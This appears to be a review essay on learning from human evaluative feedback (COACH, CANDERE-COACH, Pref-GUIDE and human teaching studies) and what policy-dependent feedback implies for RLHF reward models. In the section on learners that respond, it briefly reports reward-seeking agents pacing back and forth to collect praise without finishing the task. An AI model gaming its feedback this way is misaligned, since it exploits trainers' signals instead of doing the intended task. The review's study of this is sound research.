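CANDERE-COACH adds a classifier, a small network that estimates how likely the teacher is to approve of an action in a given state. The researchers first train it on a few examples known to be correct. During learning, the algorithm draws a batch of stored feedback and uses the classifier to score how unlikely each label is. It keeps the most plausible labels, reverses the least plausible ones and trains both the policy and the classifier on the result.

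Yuxuan Li's master's thesis on a near-identical method, *CANOR COACH* (2024), gives a formula for the proportions. For a batch of 256 labels with 30% noise, the formula gives about 179 to keep, 46 to reverse and 31 to discard.

Li and colleagues compared the algorithm with two versions of Deep COACH. One received an equal amount of clean feedback at the start, and the other had the classifier's own clean examples in its replay buffer. Each experiment had ten runs.

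| Task | 30% wrong | 40% wrong | Clean examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Learned well | Learned, but with unstable performance | 20 at 30% noise, 25 at 40% |
| Door Key | Beat both versions of Deep COACH | Beat both | 12 |
| Lunar Lander | Beat both, which never reached the success score of 200 | Beat both, but ended below 200 | 150 |

Li and colleagues summarize this as successful learning with up to 40% of the feedback incorrect, which overstates the Lunar Lander result. Reversing suspect labels was essential there, because when the algorithm only discarded them, it did worse than Deep COACH even at 30% noise.

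The classifier also has to keep learning. In a Cart Pole test with 30% noise and 25 clean examples, a fixed classifier became less accurate as the agent reached new states, while one that kept training eventually selected labels that were about 95% correct. At 40% noise, the share of correct labels fell and fluctuated.

The clean examples require more expert knowledge than their small number suggests. Each one gives the expert's best action in some state, and the researchers mark every other action there as wrong. With four possible actions in Lunar Lander, 150 examples become 600 labels. Someone has to know the best action to provide these examples, whereas evaluative feedback is appealing because a trainer only has to recognize good behavior. When Li and colleagues put errors into the clean set as well, the method still worked in Cart Pole with 10% or 20% noise but began to fail at 30%.

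### When a changed judgment looks like an error

Li and colleagues assume that each action in each state has one correct label. CANDERE-COACH therefore keeps the COACH update but drops the claim that people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy. Its filter for wrong feedback doesn't depend on COACH, since a version built on Deep TAMER also learned Cart Pole with 30% noise.

The algorithm requires the share of wrong labels, and Li's thesis includes a way to estimate it by counting conflicts between labels. Labels conflict if the teacher praises an action in one state and criticizes it in a similar one, or praises two different actions in similar states. Li describes COACH as assuming policy-dependent feedback, yet policy shaping would produce both kinds of conflict, since the teacher first praises a mediocre action, then criticizes it and praises a better one.

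The filter could make the same mistake, although nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose that after early praise, the classifier assigns a 90% probability to approval of the mediocre action. When the trainer starts to criticize the action, the algorithm treats the new label as a likely error and may change it back to praise. That would be worse than the stale feedback in Deep COACH's replay buffer, because it would reverse the trainer's current feedback. The experiments couldn't reveal the problem because the scripted teacher's standard never changed.

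The wrong labels were also unrealistically simple, because every signal had the same chance of being reversed. People are more likely to make mistakes on close calls or when they are tired. Li and colleagues left other kinds of noise and a study with human trainers to future work. Two of them later studied other kinds of noise in feedback that compares pieces of behavior, in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026). The paper defines noise that depends on what the behavior looks like or on how close the comparison is.

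### Work from 2025 and 2026

No algorithm from 2025 or 2026 appears to build directly on Deep COACH. The most similar is *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), a method for learning from live feedback. Ji and Chen observe that a trainer may reward exploratory behavior early on and penalize it later. COACH treats such a change as information about the policy, but they treat it as an inconsistency to work around. They compare feedback signals only within five-second windows, assuming that the trainer's standard hardly changes in that time. Each window of ten signals gives 45 comparisons, which they use to train a reward model that can provide feedback after the trainer leaves.

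This is a reasonable way to handle policy-dependent feedback without modeling it. If two signals concern the same state and the policy hasn't changed between them, the V in Q − V cancels and the difference between the signals is a difference in Q. V doesn't cancel this way when the signals concern different states, and most windows will contain several states.

Interest in wrong feedback has moved toward language models and automated judges. *CleanRM* (2026) presents an RLHF method that, like CANDERE-COACH, combines noisy feedback with a small clean set, here 5% of the clean training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) cites CANDERE-COACH as earlier work on wrong feedback, but its unreliable critic is a vision model that judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer.

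MacGlashan co-authored *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026), which describes agents whose style of play can be changed during a game. Programmers write a reward for each style, such as saving fuel in a racing game or fighting with traps in *Horizon Forbidden West*, and the agent trains with many different weights on these rewards. A player can then "coach" the trained agent by changing the weights, which changed its behavior in under a second on average in tests of switching weapons. Although the title suggests a return to COACH, the agents don't learn from live praise or criticism, and changing the weights doesn't teach them anything new.

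## Whether feedback depends on the policy: evidence from people and from RLHF

The virtual-dog experiment showed that people can judge the same step differently depending on what the dog did before. Mark Ho and Michael Littman, who co-wrote the COACH paper, also worked on a larger study with a similar dog. That study, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), examined whether people use rewards and punishments as incentives or as signals of which actions are correct. It was not designed to test COACH and does not cite it, but some of its experiments show how feedback changes as a learner improves.

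### Feedback as a signal

A learner that treats feedback as an incentive tries to collect as much of it as possible. A learner that treats it as a signal tries to work out what the teacher wants. Ho and colleagues describe the second kind of learner with Bayes' rule:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) · Π P(f | s, a, π*)

Here π* is the policy the teacher wants, h is everything that has happened so far, and the product runs over all the feedback f. The learner starts with a belief P(π*) about which policy the teacher might want, and each signal makes some policies more likely and others less. In the simplest version, the learner expects a reward when its action matches π* and a punishment when it doesn't.

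Like COACH, this model treats feedback as a comment on an action, not as something the learner should try to maximize. But its formula doesn't include the learner's current policy, so it is policy-independent in the COACH paper's terms. Feedback in the signaling model depends on how an action compares with what the teacher wants the agent to do, whereas in COACH it depends on how the action compares with what the agent usually does.

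The theory behind it comes from Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*. They argue that a learner should read feedback as information about an action's value, the future reward it makes possible if the learner chooses well afterwards. If a mother scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair next to a counter with a knife on it, the child can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are also bad. Silence leaves the learner's estimates unchanged, much as it leaves a policy unchanged under the original COACH rule. However, the value is the teacher's own estimate and doesn't depend on the learner's habits. The two 2017 papers MacGlashan co-wrote both treat feedback as a comment on behavior, but they measure that behavior against different standards.

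### A dog that improves

In the 2019 experiments, a dog had to walk to a house across a grid of nine tiles. From the bottom left corner, it had to go up twice and then right twice, avoiding the four garden tiles. In the first set of experiments, people judged single steps, each by a different dog. In the main experiment of that set, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that a reward-seeking dog could exploit by walking in a loop. These participants saw no history of behavior, so their feedback could not depend on a dog's policy.

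In the second set, participants trained one dog over several "game days". They believed they were teaching the dog, but it followed a script in which it improved regardless of their feedback. They gave feedback with a slider from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (treats), with "Good dog!" at 0.5. After several days, the dog took three correct steps and then returned to the start through the garden.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
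|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 37 | 41 |
| Perfect days before the loop | 2 | 7 |
| Daily change in reward for a correct step | −0.034 | −0.047 |
| Estimated reward for a correct step on the day of the loop | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Total feedback for the six-step loop | +0.67 | +0.19, not reliably different from zero |

These figures cover only the first three correct steps, not the last one into the house. Praise declined as the dog improved, which COACH predicts and the simplest signaling model doesn't. But after seven perfect days, people still gave almost as much as a "Good dog!" for each correct step. The signaling model explains this better than COACH, which predicts that feedback will fall to zero because an action that an agent always takes has an advantage of zero.

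The continued praise rules out feedback that exactly equals the advantage, at least for these participants. It is still consistent with the weaker condition that COACH needs in order to converge, which allows a trainer to be too generous as long as it is by the same amount for every action in a given state. We can't tell from the experiment whether participants met that condition, because they saw the perfect dog take only one action in most states.

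The decline is also weaker evidence for COACH than it seems, because participants may have become bored. Everyone in each experiment saw the same dog, so there was no comparison group whose dog performed equally well throughout the same number of days. Day 13 of the second experiment could have helped to separate these explanations, because the dog went back to making many mistakes after the loop. If praise depends on the policy, correct steps should have received more praise again that day, which boredom wouldn't explain. But the published analysis of rewards stops at day 12.

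*Social is special* notes that people often withdraw feedback once a learner has succeeded, which suggests another reason for the decline. A teacher who is sending a message has little reason to repeat it after the learner has understood, even if the teacher always judges actions by the same standard. So a decline in praise, like the one during Deep COACH training, is consistent with both accounts. A change of sign is more informative, because a teacher with a fixed standard would have no reason to praise a mediocre step at first and criticize it later. The original comparison between improving and steady dogs is therefore more useful evidence than any of these declines, despite its small effect.

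The second set does support one assumption that COACH needs, that trainers know roughly what the agent's policy is. Without that knowledge, they couldn't judge an action against the policy. Participants rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings closely tracked its true ability (average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93). They were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before (0.44 and 0.49).

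### Learners that respond

In the third set, the learner reacted to the feedback. Each of its three experiments had 180 participants, who each trained one of six algorithms for ten game days. Four algorithms tried to maximize reward and two used the signaling model. In the first experiment the dog took a random action 20% of the time, and in the second it took no random actions. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

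Participants taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they had much more success getting the signaling learners to finish the task than the reward-seeking ones, which tended to walk back and forth along the path collecting praise. In simulations, a scripted teacher who mainly rewarded reaching the goal could teach all six algorithms in the time available, which showed that the task itself was not the problem.

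People did not adapt when a learner exploited their praise. In the first experiment, they gave signaling and reward-seeking learners almost identical rewards for correct intermediate steps (p = 0.86). Among the reward-seeking learners, those that planned ahead were the best at exploiting praise, yet they received slightly more of it than those that learned by trial and error.

This is strong evidence against treating human feedback as an ordinary reward, so it supports the starting point that COACH and TAMER share. It is weaker evidence on whether feedback depends on the policy. COACH doesn't clearly predict that people would judge a correct step differently when a circling dog took it. A dog that walks in circles takes the same correct steps out of habit, so once both kinds of dog have settled into a routine, the advantage of those steps is close to zero for each.

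Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model doesn't account for earlier findings that learners can take praise as a bad sign if they think the teacher knows how able they are. To explain these findings, they suggest letting feedback depend on the teacher's belief about the learner's competence as well as on whether the action is correct. That would bring the signaling model closer to COACH, although competence is a much coarser quantity than the probability of each action in each state.

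### Fifty trainers who changed their ratings

The most extensive data on changing feedback come from Pref-GUIDE, which handles the changes by comparing only ratings given within five seconds of each other. Ji and Chen analyzed recordings of 50 people who had trained agents for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes each in a treasure search and hide-and-seek. Each rating, between −1 and 1, applies to a clip of three consecutive images and the agent's actions.

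Ji and Chen used a pre-trained image network to turn the clips into numbers, then plotted them so that similar clips appeared close together. Neighboring clips often had very different ratings, though this was less obvious in bowling. For one trainer, they also picked eight clips per game and, for each, found the most similar clip at least 100 time steps away. Some of these pairs looked nearly identical but had very different ratings.

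Ji and Chen conclude that people's standards shift during training, as trainers begin to expect more purposeful behavior. Their plots show that ratings varied, but not whether they changed over time, because the colors represent the rating and not when the trainer gave it. They also report no statistic for how much of the variation is related to time. The same variation could come from inattention, slow reactions, or clips too short to show whether the agent was searching a new area or revisiting an old one.

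Their method provides some indirect support. It worked noticeably worse when they removed the five-second limit and compared ratings from the whole session. This suggests that ratings given far apart are harder to compare, but not necessarily because the trainer's standard changes. Clips within five seconds of each other also tend to show similar situations, which makes them easier to compare.

If trainers raise their expectations because the agent has improved, then what Ji and Chen call inconsistency is policy dependence under another name. If expectations rise simply because time has passed, it isn't. In an ordinary session the agent improves as time passes, so the recordings can't easily separate the two. An experimenter could do so by controlling which version of the agent the trainer sees. The following predictions are for ratings of the same behavior in the same situation:

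| Explanation | The agent never changes | An early version returns late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | No trend | No systematic change |
| Fatigue, or a standard that shifts with time | Ratings drift | Ratings do not return to their early level |
| Policy dependence | No trend once the trainer knows the agent | Ratings move back toward their early level |

The last column is the most useful because the explanations predict different results, even if several are partly true. The trainer would need time to notice that the agent had become worse.

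### How later work cites the claim

Later work often repeats, without adding evidence, the claim that people's feedback depends on the learner's policy. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) divide methods into policy-independent ones such as TAMER and policy-dependent ones such as COACH, but the only evidence they cite for policy-dependent feedback is the COACH paper. They don't argue that either view of feedback is right in general, although two of the four, Peter Stone and Garrett Warnell, had helped develop TAMER or Deep TAMER.

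They warn that feedback may vary with the task and the trainer. Some people mostly reward correct actions, some mostly punish mistakes, and some rarely respond. Instructions can also affect feedback. In one experiment they describe, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it. If feedback is this flexible, it may depend on the policy for some trainers and not for others, and a single experiment with one set of instructions can't establish a general rule.

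Five years later, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists COACH as a method in which feedback is "treated as policy-dependent advantage". This wording accurately describes what the algorithm assumes, but it should not be read as a finding about people.

### Ratings and comparisons in RLHF

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), an early paper on RLHF with neural networks, cites COACH. It objects that COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback, which would take far too long for games that need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, which could then score as much behavior as the agent needed. Zhang and colleagues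 report that people had to judge as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

Whether policy dependence matters for RLHF depends largely on whether people rate answers one at a time or compare them. The argument that follows is an inference from the COACH claim, not a published result. Suppose that people rate a language model's answers relative to the average quality they have come to expect from it:

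| Answer | Quality | Model's average at the time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| C | 6 | 7 | −1 |

A reward model fitted to these ratings would learn that A and B are equally good, although B is twice as good on this scale. It would also learn that A is better than C, although C is better. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the ratings don't record the average that people had in mind.

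The same ratings would work for COACH if it used each one immediately. An early +1 for A would correctly make answers like A more likely, and a later −1 for C would correctly make answers like C less likely. Problems arise when someone pools feedback from different stages of training and treats it as a fixed measure of quality. Deep COACH's replay buffer has a similar problem.

A simple check would be to have people rate the same few answers at every stage of training. If an answer's rating falls from +1 to −3, people's standard has risen by four points, and researchers can correct the other ratings accordingly. No correction is needed if the ratings stay the same. This would also test whether COACH's claim that feedback depends on the learner's current policy applies to language models.

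Comparisons avoid most of the problem. If a person compares two answers to the same prompt, the average b that they have in mind applies to both:

(q₁ − b) − (q₂ − b) = q₁ − q₂

Here q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the two answers. The average cancels even if one answer comes from an old version of the model and the other from a new one, as long as the person judges both by the same standard. RLHF usually uses such comparisons as data, so a reward model can learn from old comparisons without its scores depending on an outdated average.

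The average may not cancel when people compare clips that start in different situations, as in Pref-GUIDE's five-second windows. Even when it does, preferences can still depend on the policy, because Q in COACH depends on what the agent will do next. This makes no difference when people compare complete answers, because nothing follows them. But if they compare two first steps of a long task, such as two ways to begin fixing a program, they may prefer the one that this agent is more likely to finish well. That preference could change as the agent improves.

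### Regret, a different kind of advantage

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose between clips by the total reward in each. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, the developers of TAMER, have proposed a different explanation together with other colleagues. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), they suggest that people compare clips by regret, or how far the behavior in each clip falls short of optimal behavior:

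regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

The sum runs over the steps in the clip, and the stars mean that the agent is assumed to behave optimally from then on. Each term is the advantage under the optimal policy with its sign reversed. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model based on reward predicts that people will choose between them at random. The first clip has zero regret. In the second, each step wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so the regret is 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

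Knox and colleagues tested the two models with people recruited online, who learned the rules of a delivery game on a grid and then chose between pairs of clips. Regret predicted their choices better than total reward did. This supports the idea, which COACH is also based on, that people judge actions partly by what those actions make possible later.

However, regret doesn't depend on the agent's current policy, because optimal behavior stays the same while the agent learns. In the earlier example, where three actions have Q values of 0, 5 and 10, the advantages under the optimal policy are always −10, −5 and 0. The middle action is always the same size of mistake, whereas in COACH it goes from better than average to worse than average as the agent improves. The evidence for regret therefore supports using some kind of advantage to model human judgment, but not COACH's claim that people's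 standard changes as the agent learns. It doesn't refute that claim either, because comparing two recorded clips is different from training one agent and watching it change.

Knox and colleagues argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023) that if people's preferences follow regret but researchers assume they follow reward, the "reward model" approximates the optimal advantage. The simplest way to use such a model is to take the action with the highest score in each state, without adding up future scores. TAMER uses predicted feedback in the same way. On this interpretation, a reward model in RLHF may well learn an advantage from people, but one closer to what TAMER assumes than to what COACH assumes.
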